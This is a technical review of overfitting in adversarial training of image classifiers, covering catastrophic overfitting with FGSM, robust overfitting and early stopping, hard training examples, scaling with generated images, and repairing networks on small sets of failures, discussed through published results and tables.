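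Their remedy adapts the kind of limit to each image, moving it closer to an $\ell_2$ limit when the gradient is concentrated. On ImageNet, with a limit of 6, plain FGSM training gave 0.08% accuracy against 50-step PGD. Random starts raised this to 16.49%, and the adaptive limit to 19.79%. With a limit of 2, plain FGSM didn't collapse and reached 38.21%, slightly above the adaptive method's 37.94%. Single-step training therefore doesn't always collapse, and small limits appear to be safer.

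### Where the explanations disagree

Pan disagrees with Zhao and colleagues about whether the collapse lowers the training loss. If the network learns to recognize a trigger in the perturbed images, they become easier to classify and the loss should fall. Pan found almost no change in the loss. But in one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on FGSM images rose from 34.31% when the network was most robust to 76.62% at the end of training, which is hard to reconcile with a flat loss. Zhao and colleagues used a perturbation limit twice as large as Pan's, so they may have studied a different form of the collapse.

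They also disagree about which weights are responsible. Zhao and colleagues suspect a small number of outliers, while Pan concludes that the damage is spread throughout the network. Pan took a collapsed network and restored the blocks of weights that had changed the most, about a fifth of the total. Accuracy against PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

Mehouachi and Jabari's account could be compatible with either of the others. A concentrated gradient would explain why FGSM perturbs images in a poor direction, but not why training concentrates the gradient. Since remedies based on each account prevented the collapse in some settings, their success doesn't show which account is right. Under all three accounts, FGSM has stopped finding the harmful perturbations by the end of the collapse.

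### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients no longer lead an attack to misclassified images that still exist near the original. The curved loss described by Teymourian and colleagues is one cause, because the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss at images further away.

A network can also fit the attack by becoming extremely confident. If the correct class leads its only serious rival by $m$ in the scores that the network converts into probabilities, the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/(1+e^m)$. This factor is 0.7% for a lead of 5 and about two billionths for a lead of 20. An attack that takes only a few steps may stall in such a flat region, while a longer one still succeeds.

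Zhao and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test attack matters. The table gives the accuracy in percent of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16. Both were trained with a single-step method that starts from perturbations computed in earlier epochs, but training for one also included the penalty on shared class patterns.

| Test | Collapsed network | Network with the penalty |
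|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 88.07 | 59.69 |
| FGSM | 80.03 | 42.02 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11.40 | 37.25 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 6.75 | 32.20 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 3.74 | 30.99 |
| AutoAttack | 0.08 | 22.19 |

The collapsed network does much better than the network with the penalty on FGSM and ordinary images, but it fails on almost every image against AutoAttack. The network with the penalty is more robust, but its accuracy on ordinary images is 28 points lower.

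An attack with several steps can still be an unreliable test. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy against ten-step PGD fell. Two other collapsed networks still had about 25% accuracy against 50-step PGD but only 7.5% against AutoAttack. One of them kept 59% accuracy against ten-step PGD on the validation images, so a validation check with that attack wouldn't have stopped the training.

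A researcher can increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling, and try images made against other networks. If those images lower accuracy more than a direct attack does, the gradients are probably misleading. Higher accuracy on perturbed images than on ordinary ones also suggests a problem, because a working attack shouldn't make images easier to classify.

### Deepfake detectors trained on one attack

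In these examples, the training attack was weaker than the test attack. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained detectors of manipulated faces on each of three attacks and tested them on all three. The attacks were FGSM, a four-step PGD and FPBA, which alters both pixels and the frequencies that make up an image.

For each of five detector designs, they generated attack images against a detector with ordinary training, then trained a new detector of the same design on 80% ordinary images and 20% attacked ones. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the five designs.

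| Training attack | PGD test | FGSM test | FPBA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| FGSM | 50.6 | 0.4 | 43.4 |
| FPBA | 52.3 | 32.1 | 1.4 |
| All three | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Training on any one attack gave some protection against the others, but far less than against the attack used in training. The PGD-trained detectors resisted PGD almost perfectly but still failed on 31% of FGSM images, although FGSM is the weaker attack and had the same limit on perturbation size. Detectors that had become insensitive to all small changes would have resisted both attacks, so these seem to have learned the particular patterns that PGD adds to images.

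The 0.1% figure is also surprisingly low. On ordinary images, a detector trained this way ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real face 95.5% of the time, which implies an error rate above 0.1%. Unless the tests included only images that the original detectors got right, attacked images had become easier to classify than ordinary ones. That would resemble label leaking, though Serrano and colleagues didn't test for it.

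All the test attacks targeted the original detectors, not the retrained ones. The results therefore show how well the detectors handled old kinds of attack image, and a fresh search against the retrained detectors might succeed much more often.

The protection also failed to carry over to another video collection, Celeb-DF. There, attacks made against the same design succeeded 53.0% of the time before adversarial training, 58.4% after training on PGD and 66.1% after training on FGSM. Accuracy on ordinary Celeb-DF images improved slightly, so testing only on those images would not have revealed the increased vulnerability to attacks.

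### Gains and costs of using several attacks

Training on all three attacks reduced the average success rate on the original collection from 85.7% to 1.1%. Much of that protection depended on including each attack in training. When Serrano and colleagues left one attack out, that attack succeeded 29.7% to 35.7% of the time. FPBA succeeded 35.7% of the time after training on both PGD and FGSM, more often than after training on PGD alone. Adding a second attack to the training data doesn't reliably protect against a third, at least when the number of attacked images stays the same.

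The results also depended on which detector designs the training images were made against. The detectors trained on all three attacks failed on 20.1% of images made against other designs. Training on images made against all five designs reduced this to 6.2%, but failures on images made against a detector's own design rose from 1.1% to 5.2%. On Celeb-DF, attacks succeeded more often after training on even this most varied set than before adversarial training.

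Na and colleagues found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. They added multi-step images made against an already defended network to the one-step images made during training. Accuracy rose against multi-step attacks but fell against one-step attacks.

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 21 attacks, including small pixel changes, fog, blur and distortions. They took a CIFAR-10 network already adversarially trained against small per-pixel changes and trained it for ten more epochs. Its weighted average accuracy over the 21 attacks rose from 33.5% to 51–52%, depending on the method, and its accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall. But they trained and tested on the same 21 attacks, so these results don't show how the network would handle a new attack.

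Training on one attack can reduce accuracy against another. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the network on one attack at a time, training on small pixel changes usually improved accuracy against the other kinds of distortion. But training on most of those other kinds reduced accuracy against small pixel changes, and the losses over all pairs of attacks outweighed the gains. Mixing the attacks throughout training avoided most of these losses, although accuracy against small pixel changes still declined slightly as the researchers added more kinds of distortion.

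Computing time depends on how the attacks are mixed. Generating images with all 21 attacks at every step took about 47,000 seconds, while choosing one attack per step took about 2,400. On CIFAR-10, the best of the slow methods averaged 52.1% and Wang and colleagues' fast method averaged 51.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

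## Overfitting when new examples are made at every step

Adversarial training with PGD avoids the weak attacks of the last section and rarely repeats a perturbed image, but it can still overfit. Robust accuracy on test images may rise for a hundred epochs and then fall for the next hundred, while robust accuracy on training images keeps improving. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

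### New perturbations of old photographs

Mądry and colleagues' objective is an average over all the images a network might meet. The training program has only a fixed list of $n$ photographs with labels, so in practice it minimises a sum over that list:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

PGD searches for the inner maximum again at every training step, so the perturbation $\delta_i$ changes, but the photograph $x_i$ and its label $y_i$ stay the same. Over 200 epochs, the classifier trains on each photograph 200 times. If a perturbation can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, two perturbed versions of the same photograph differ by at most 16 levels at any pixel, apart from any random cropping or mirroring.

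A network can therefore memorise the neighbourhood of a photograph instead of a single picture, learning that everything within 8 levels of that photograph is a frog without learning much about frogs. If the neighbourhoods of differently labelled photographs don't overlap, a flexible enough network could bring the total training loss close to zero this way. Even a perfect attack on the training photographs would then find no misclassified images.

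### The rise in robust error

Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. PGD took ten steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. They cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust error on the test images (100% minus robust accuracy) fell to its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs.

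The table gives error in percent for this and three other datasets. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. "Best" is the point in training where robust error was lowest.

| Dataset | Limit | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Ordinary error, best | Ordinary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
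| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the first three datasets, error on ordinary images fell slightly while robust error rose, so testing only on ordinary images would not have revealed the increase.

ImageNet shows the largest rise in robust error but is the least clear case of overfitting. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network rather than training one from the start. Its robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose to 85.5%. Over the last five epochs, robust error varied with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, and ordinary error rose too. Unstable training may account for some of the rise.

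Robust overfitting also appeared with single-step FGSM training, so the attack's strength doesn't seem to be the cause. Robust error rose from 53.7% to 59.8% at a step size small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning rate schedules. The curves became smoother, but robust performance still declined and its best point was worse, so the sudden drop in the learning rate doesn't explain the overfitting either. A short FGSM run of 50 epochs avoided the decline and ended at 53.2% robust error, but longer runs on that kind of schedule overfitted again.

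Longer training, rather than larger network size, raised robust error. Beyond a certain size, making the network wider lowered this error both at its best point in training and at the end, though the final error remained much higher than the best at every width.

### Stopping on freshly attacked images

The obvious remedy is to keep the weights from before the decline. Researchers were already doing this, but they did not always recognise how much it mattered. TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many took for a substantial advance over PGD training. That figure came from weights saved soon after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, the robust error was 50.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, had a robust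 error of 42.3% against the same attack.

Picking the best point in training by its test-set error leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs held out. They used a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and chose the weights with the lowest robust error on the held-out photographs. Those weights had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% at the best point of the run.

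This held-out set reveals the overfitting because the network never trains on its photographs and because PGD attacks them again at each check, using the current weights. A fixed set of perturbed images saved early in training would go out of date and could miss the decline. An attack on the training photographs, however strong, wouldn't reveal the overfitting because the network has learned to resist attacks on those particular photographs.

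A thousand photographs are enough to detect the decline, because a ResNet-18 can lose about 8 points by the end of training and the standard error is only 1.6 points at an error rate of 47%. Every check also uses the same photographs, so much of the sampling error cancels in comparisons between two points in the run. Each check takes ten PGD steps on the 1,000 images, which adds about 2% to the computation of an epoch.

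Rice and colleagues then tested whether other common remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. They tried $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties on large weights. They also tried cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Finally, they added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The table gives robust test error in percent for the ResNet-18.

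| Method | Best | End |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 photographs | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| 500,000 extra images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

None of the methods beat early stopping when used in its place. Adding the penalties, cutout or mixup to early stopping gained at most 0.4 points, less than the standard error of a test on 10,000 images.

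The exception was training with the extra images, where robust error swung widely from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points around the final average of 47.1%. Rice and colleagues attribute the difference between 40.2% and 47.1% to these swings rather than to a steady worsening. Each measurement has a standard error of only about 0.5 points, so the swings are real differences between saved weights, and choosing a good moment to stop brought a real gain.

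### Hard photographs and fixed labels

Several researchers have tried to identify the training photographs that cause the decline. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10's training photographs by how often a network misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 of adversarial training, robust accuracy began to rise on the hardest 10,000 photographs and fall on the test set, while accuracy on the easiest 10,000 stayed the same.

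An attack affects hard photographs most. Suppose a simple two-class classifier gives the correct class a score $s$ and a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the attack lowers every score by 2. For an easy photograph with a score of 6, the probability of the wrong class rises from 0.2% to 1.8%. For a hard one with a score of 1, it rises from 27% to 73%. After the attack, the hard photograph accounts for most of the loss, and the classifier may have no general pattern left for classifying it.

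Lee and colleagues tested for memorisation by training one network with the 5,000 hardest photographs and one without them. Robust accuracy on those photographs was up to 100% in the network trained on them and 0% in the other. Networks trained without the 5,000 easiest photographs still got many of them right. Some of this contrast comes from how the photographs were chosen, since the hardest are by definition the ones that networks tend to get wrong.

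A better test used only the hardest 10,000 photographs as training data. Ordinary training on them gave 77.6% accuracy on ordinary test images, almost as good as the 78.5% from the easiest 10,000. Adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 39.6% with the easiest 10,000 but only 8.7% with the hardest, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes. The hard photographs contain patterns that generalise to new images, but apparently none that still work when those images are attacked.

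When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest photographs from the full training set, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, though accuracy on ordinary images fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. In another experiment, they gave the 5,000 hardest photographs random labels and robust accuracy hardly changed, so the correct labels seem to help robustness no more than random ones.

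If memorising labels is the problem, softer labels should help. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing on the hardest photographs. This raised robust accuracy about as much as removing those photographs did, and lowered ordinary accuracy less. They also describe how Dong and colleagues had earlier shown that networks can memorise perturbed images even with random labels, and suspected that fixed labels cause robust overfitting. Several methods against robust overfitting therefore replace the fixed label with a running average of the network's own predictions.

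Fitting noisy labels has a cost in theory as well. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study models that predict a number and whose error is the squared difference from the true value. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise in the labels, $R$ the average error on unperturbed training data, and $c$ the most that an attack can change the model's output. The robust test error then exceeds the robust training error by at least

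$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{R} + c\big)^2$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $R = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.21. A model that has fitted the noise in its training labels has a low training error, but no model can have an average error below $\sigma^2$ on new data. The result explains the gap, but not why test error should rise as training continues.

### Photographs with a small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which training images cause the overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits from 0 to 10 and found robust overfitting only at the larger limits. Most training images had a small loss when the limit was small, but larger limits produced a mixture of small and large losses.

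Either the large-loss or the small-loss images in the mixture could be causing the decline in robust accuracy, so Yu and colleagues removed one group at a time, with the perturbation limit fixed at 8. Removing large-loss images from epoch 100 onwards did not stop the decline, but removing small-loss images from the start of training did. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had been larger before epoch 100 and became small afterwards. Yu and colleagues suggest that as the network grows more robust, perturbations within the limit no longer make these images difficult, and further training on them only makes the network fit them more closely.

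Their remedy acts on any perturbed image whose loss is below 1.5, meaning the network gives the correct class a probability above 22%. They tried two ways of preventing a closer fit. Loss scaling multiplies these small losses to bring them up to 1.5. Weight perturbation shifts the weights to raise the small losses before each update is computed. The table gives the ResNet-18's robust accuracy in percent at its best point in training and at the end.

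| Training | PGD, best | PGD, end | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 52.3 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 42.1 |
| With loss scaling | 56.9 | 56.9 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| With weight perturbation | 58.5 | 57.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

Both versions nearly eliminate the decline. But the network with loss scaling does much better than the standard network against 20-step PGD and far worse against AutoAttack, so the absence of a decline doesn't prove robustness if the test attack is too weak. Weight perturbation does improve the AutoAttack results, which makes it the better evidence that preventing a close fit to small-loss images helps.

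Yu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues may partly be describing the same photographs at different times. A photograph that is hard at epoch 90 can have a small loss at epoch 150 because the network has memorised it by then. But if so, removing the large-loss images at epoch 100 should have reduced the overfitting, and it didn't. The two groups also selected photographs differently, one by current loss and the other by errors accumulated over training, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also measured different things. Lee and colleagues' baseline of 51.8% is close to the best accuracy of Yu and colleagues' standard network and well above its final accuracy, so the gain from removing hard photographs doesn't show that removing them prevents the decline in accuracy.

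### When fitting the training set does no harm

Overfitting is called benign when a network fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that this can also happen in vision transformers under adversarial attack. These networks divide an image into patches and learn how much weight, or attention, to give each one.

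The proof concerns a simplified transformer with two layers and artificial images. In each image, one patch contains a signal that identifies the class and the others contain random noise. The signal has length $\|\mu\|$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in each of a patch's $d$ values, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}$$

With $N$ training images, the main condition is that $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ exceeds some constant. A weak signal therefore requires more images, four times as many if the ratio is halved. The attack may change each patch by up to $\tau$, and $\tau$ must be small compared with the signal. Training then brings the robust training loss close to zero, and the robust test error is at most

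$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\tfrac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. If this limit is 0.03% without an attack, an attack half as strong as the signal raises it to about 14%.

A stronger attack prevents the network from learning which patches matter. The network then gives all patches nearly equal attention and behaves like a linear classifier, which can still overfit benignly but needs a stronger signal or more images to do so. Once $\tau$ is as large as the signal, no classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

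These conditions fit the explanation based on hard photographs. Every image in the proof contains the signal, and the label always matches it. In Lee and colleagues' theoretical model, by contrast, hard photographs contain no feature that survives an attack, and training on more of them lowers robust accuracy.

The theory doesn't cover CIFAR-10 as researchers normally use it. Among other things, it requires the number of values in a patch to grow at least as fast as $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of training images. For 50,000 images, $N^2$ is 2.5 billion, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Zhang and colleagues used 2 to 22 training images in their experiments on artificial images, and the boundary between high and low robust accuracy followed the predicted condition. They found the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding noise to the images to control the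 signal-to-noise ratio.

### Hundreds of millions of generated images

CIFAR-10 may also be too small for adversarial training. Yu and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that learning to resist attacks can require far more data than ordinary learning. Rice and colleagues' experiment with 500,000 extra images supports this, and researchers can now add many more using diffusion models.

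Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained a vision transformer on mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 million generated images, for the same number of epochs each time. Its robust accuracy against 40-step PGD was 56.9% with photographs alone, 66.7% when a fifth of the training images were generated, and 73.8% when nine tenths were. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose, from 77.2% to 94.4%, so the photographs alone were too few even for ordinary classification. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate robust overfitting.

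In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on the amount of data when photographs don't repeat. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image once. To these results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of weights $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

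$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data. In this formula, adding images always lowers the loss, but by less and less. A network trained on each image only once cannot memorise the image's neighbourhood by training on it repeatedly.

It can still fit the generator. Bartoldson and colleagues used seven generator settings, from very good images to poor ones, and measured quality by FID, a score that is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. The simple formula fitted the poorest images badly, so they also tried one in which the middle term becomes

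$$\Big(\frac{B}{D} + (Q \cdot \mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\Big)^{\beta}$$

As $D$ grows, $B/D$ approaches zero but the part that depends on FID remains. More images from a poor generator therefore eventually stop helping, and this happens sooner when the generator is worse. Bartoldson and colleagues call this overfitting, but in the formula the loss levels off and does not rise again.

Their most robust network reached 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack after training on 500 million images. The training mix had one CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated images. If the total includes both kinds, each photograph appeared about 1,250 times, about six times as often as in Rice and colleagues' 200 epochs. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. High robust accuracy therefore didn't depend on the real photographs, and repeating them among so many other images didn't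 prevent it.

Testing whether robust overfitting persists with this much data requires training without early stopping. Wu and colleagues report several such runs, and they always tested the last saved weights. Their smaller transformer's accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 71.3% after 2,000 epochs to 72.5% after 6,000. Their larger transformer's accuracy rose from 72.2% after 2,000 epochs to 75.0% after 10,000. If each of their epochs is 50,000 images, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' count, the longest run used each generated image about eight times and each photograph about 2,000 times.

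The decline that Rice and colleagues observed therefore doesn't appear in these results, even with some repetition. Wu and colleagues report accuracy only at the end of each run, so a small late decline could have gone unnoticed. They also don't report robust accuracy on the training images, so there may still be an overfitting gap.

Both groups also averaged the weights during training, as Pan did, but neither tested the effect of averaging separately. Bartoldson and colleagues' average covers roughly the last 200 updates, or about half an epoch at the batch size that Rice and colleagues used. An average that short would stay close to the current weights throughout a decline lasting a hundred epochs, so it probably can't prevent robust overfitting on its own. Longer averages might help more. Lee and colleagues mention a method by Chen and colleagues (2020) that combines weight averaging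 with training on another network's predictions, but if it always uses both, its results can't isolate the effect of either.

### The best robust accuracy so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison from July 2026, reports that the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, is 75.28% with a limit of 8. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to this level from 73.71% in June 2024 without any further adversarial training, by adding a step that suppresses small variations in the finished network's internal values. The resulting network classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, 5.9 points below the best network without adversarial training. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison are from 2024, so it would not include a higher score published elsewhere since then.

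More data and computing power may not raise robust accuracy to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law predicts that it levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled their best network. They judged 727 of these invalid, with some help from GPT-4's answers, because the perturbation had made the labelled object unrecognisable or made it look convincingly like something else. If people classified all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would also be about 90%. The study was small, and its participants knew its purpose.

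Early results from the same team suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images. These images keep their old labels, and a network can fit those labels only by memorising them.

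## Repairing a model on a small set of failures

Someone who finds a fault in a finished classifier may have only a few dozen examples of it and may no longer have the original training data. The usual response is fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on the new examples alone. Memorisation is easiest in this setting, because a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can fit a few dozen images in many ways that don't correct its errors on other images that trigger the same fault. Fine-tuning can also make the network misclassify images it used to get right.

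### Repair, generalization and drawdown sets

To separate these effects, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use three sets of images. The repair set contains the images used to correct the network. The generalization set contains similar images that played no part in the repair. The drawdown set contains unseen images that are not similar, usually ordinary test images. If $f$ is the network before the repair and $f'$ the network after it, then

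$$\text{generalization} = \mathrm{acc}(f', G) - \mathrm{acc}(f, G), \qquad \text{drawdown} = \mathrm{acc}(f, D) - \mathrm{acc}(f', D)$$

where $G$ is the generalization set and $D$ the drawdown set. A good repair has high generalization and low drawdown, and a negative drawdown means that the network improved on ordinary images.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their repair method with two kinds of fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning adjusted all the weights until the network classified the whole repair set correctly. The other kind adjusted one layer, penalized large changes, and stopped when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the repair set began to fall.

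### The smallest change to the weights

The paper's own method looks for the smallest change to one layer that corrects every image in the repair set. This change is hard to calculate in an ordinary network. A typical unit passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so changing a weight alters the values that active units pass on and can also switch units on or off.

Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by making two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are active. The other computes the answer, and the repair changes only this copy. Because the active units no longer depend on the change $\Delta$, the output for an image $x$ is exactly linear in it:

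$$N'(x;\Delta) = N(x) + J_x\,\Delta$$

Here $J_x$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight in the layer. The correct class must score higher than every other class, which gives one linear inequality per rival. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the smallest $\Delta$ that satisfies all the inequalities or proves that none exists.

In a small example, a network with one output gives −0.5 for an input that should give at most −0.8, and −1 for another that should give at least −0.2. If the repair changes three weights by $a$, $b$ and $c$, the outputs become $-0.5 - 0.5a$ and $-1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c$. The smallest total change that meets both limits is $a = 0.6$, $b \approx 1.13$ and $c = 0$, which brings the outputs to exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

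The guarantee covers the size of the change in the weights, but not how many ordinary images the change affects. In the photograph experiment described below, the smallest repair to an early layer could reduce accuracy on ordinary images much more than the smallest repair to a late layer.

### 752 photographs with no common fault

For this experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur used SqueezeNet, an image network with 727,626 weights, restricted to nine ImageNet classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of about 500 ordinary photographs. The repair images came from 752 photographs in Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify. SqueezeNet labelled one photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. Nobody generated these photographs or searched for ones that SqueezeNet misclassified, and it classified 18.6% of them correctly before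 any repair.

Plain fine-tuning and the minimal-change method both reached 100% accuracy on the repair set. The table shows how many percentage points of ordinary accuracy each lost, with fine-tuning run at two batch sizes. The last column shows the cautious variant's accuracy on the repair set.

| Repair photographs | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 | Minimal change | Cautious variant, repair accuracy |
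|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 24–28% |
| 200 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 20–22% |
| 400 | 13.8 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 21% |
| 752 | 15.4 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 18–19% |

Fine-tuning on all 752 photographs lowered accuracy on the 500 test photographs by 13 to 15 points, while the minimal-change method lowered it by 5.3. The 5.3 figure slightly understates the loss, because it comes from the layer whose repair lowered accuracy least on those same test photographs. Still, the difference of 8 to 10 points is too large to be due to chance.

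The cautious variant lost no ordinary accuracy, but it corrected almost nothing. These photographs have no common feature for a network to learn, which is why Sotoudeh and Thakur couldn't put together a generalization set for them. For the same reason, training on three quarters of the photographs probably did little to improve accuracy on the held-out quarter, so training stopped early. Training can also stop by chance when the held-out quarter is small. With a repair set of 100 photographs, the quarter contains only 25, so one new mistake lowers its accuracy by 4 points.

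The other two methods therefore probably scored 100% mostly through memorisation, though this can't be measured without a generalization set.

### Ten foggy digits or a hundred

Sotoudeh and Thakur studied a fault that images can share, artificial fog. They started with a small MNIST network that classified 96.5% of the 10,000 clean test digits correctly, but only 19.5% of the same digits with fog added. They used the foggy test digits as the generalization set and the clean ones as the drawdown set. The generalization set included every foggy digit, not only the misclassified ones, so it avoids the selection effect that inflates scores on old counterexamples.

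The repair set consisted of lines, each running from a clean training digit to a foggy version of it, with the fog thickening along the way. The minimal-change method guarantees the correct answer at every point on a line. The network's output along a line is made up of straight pieces, so checking the ends of each piece is enough. This required 1,730 points for 10 lines and 16,024 for 100. Fine-tuning used the same number of points, sampled at random from the lines.

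In the table, the first number is the gain on unseen foggy digits and the second is the loss on clean ones, both in percentage points.

| Lines | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Minimal change, layer 2 | Minimal change, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 / 56.0 | 27.5 / 8.3 | 30.7 / 1.3 | 32.1 / 5.7 |
| 25 | 22.4 / 36.5 | 51.0 / 3.8 | 35.5 / 1.8 | 38.3 / 5.5 |
| 50 | −8.2 / 85.2 | 55.8 / 4.7 | 38.3 / 2.6 | 44.5 / 5.9 |
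| 100 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 60.0 / 3.2 | 42.9 / 2.4 | 46.0 / 5.9 |

Fine-tuning with 10 lines and the higher learning rate cut accuracy on clean digits from 96.5% to 40.5% and hardly improved accuracy on foggy ones. The lower rate raised accuracy on foggy digits by 27.5 percentage points and reduced it on clean digits by 8.3. Both networks learned their repair points, so the difference between them appeared only on unseen digits.

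The learning rate matters because plain fine-tuning has no mechanism for preserving the network's old behaviour. Many settings of the weights fit a small repair set. Small steps tend to reach settings close to the original weights, where most of the old behaviour survives, while large steps can overshoot and end far away. In the 50-line run at the higher rate, fine-tuning never fitted the repair points. Its final accuracy was 11.3% on both clean and foggy digits, which is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network was probably classifying every image as a 1.

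A larger repair set helps because fewer bad solutions fit it. Ten lines provide 1,730 points but only ten handwritten digits. Ten digits picked at random would cover six or seven of the ten classes on average, and fine-tuning on them would do nothing to preserve the network's ability to recognise the rest. A hundred would almost certainly cover all ten classes, in several people's handwriting. At the lower rate, going from 10 lines to 100 more than doubled the gain on fog and reduced the drop in accuracy on clean digits from 8.3 points to 3.2.

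Sotoudeh and Thakur present these results as favouring minimal change, but the results clearly do so only for the smallest repair set. With 25 or more lines, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate improved accuracy on foggy digits more than either minimal repair did, and it reduced accuracy on clean digits less than the repair to layer 3 did. A change just large enough to correct the repair set may be too small to correct other foggy digits. The main advantage of the minimal-change method is that it avoids the risk of choosing a bad learning rate.

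### Repairing one image at a time

The repair set can be as small as a single image. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) presents Arachne, a method designed to limit forgetting by changing only a few weights, about five in a typical repair. Arachne selects weights on the connections to the last layer that contribute strongly to the error or to the output. It then searches for new values that correct the failure and keep 200 correctly classified training images correct.

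Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to repair a CIFAR-10 classifier on 20 misclassified images, one after another, and 15 of the repairs worked. Accuracy on 5,000 other test images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers. Some repairs generalised. One that corrected a horse labelled as a car also corrected more than 30 unseen images and raised accuracy by 0.28 points, while another, for a deer labelled as a bird, lowered accuracy by 0.64 points.

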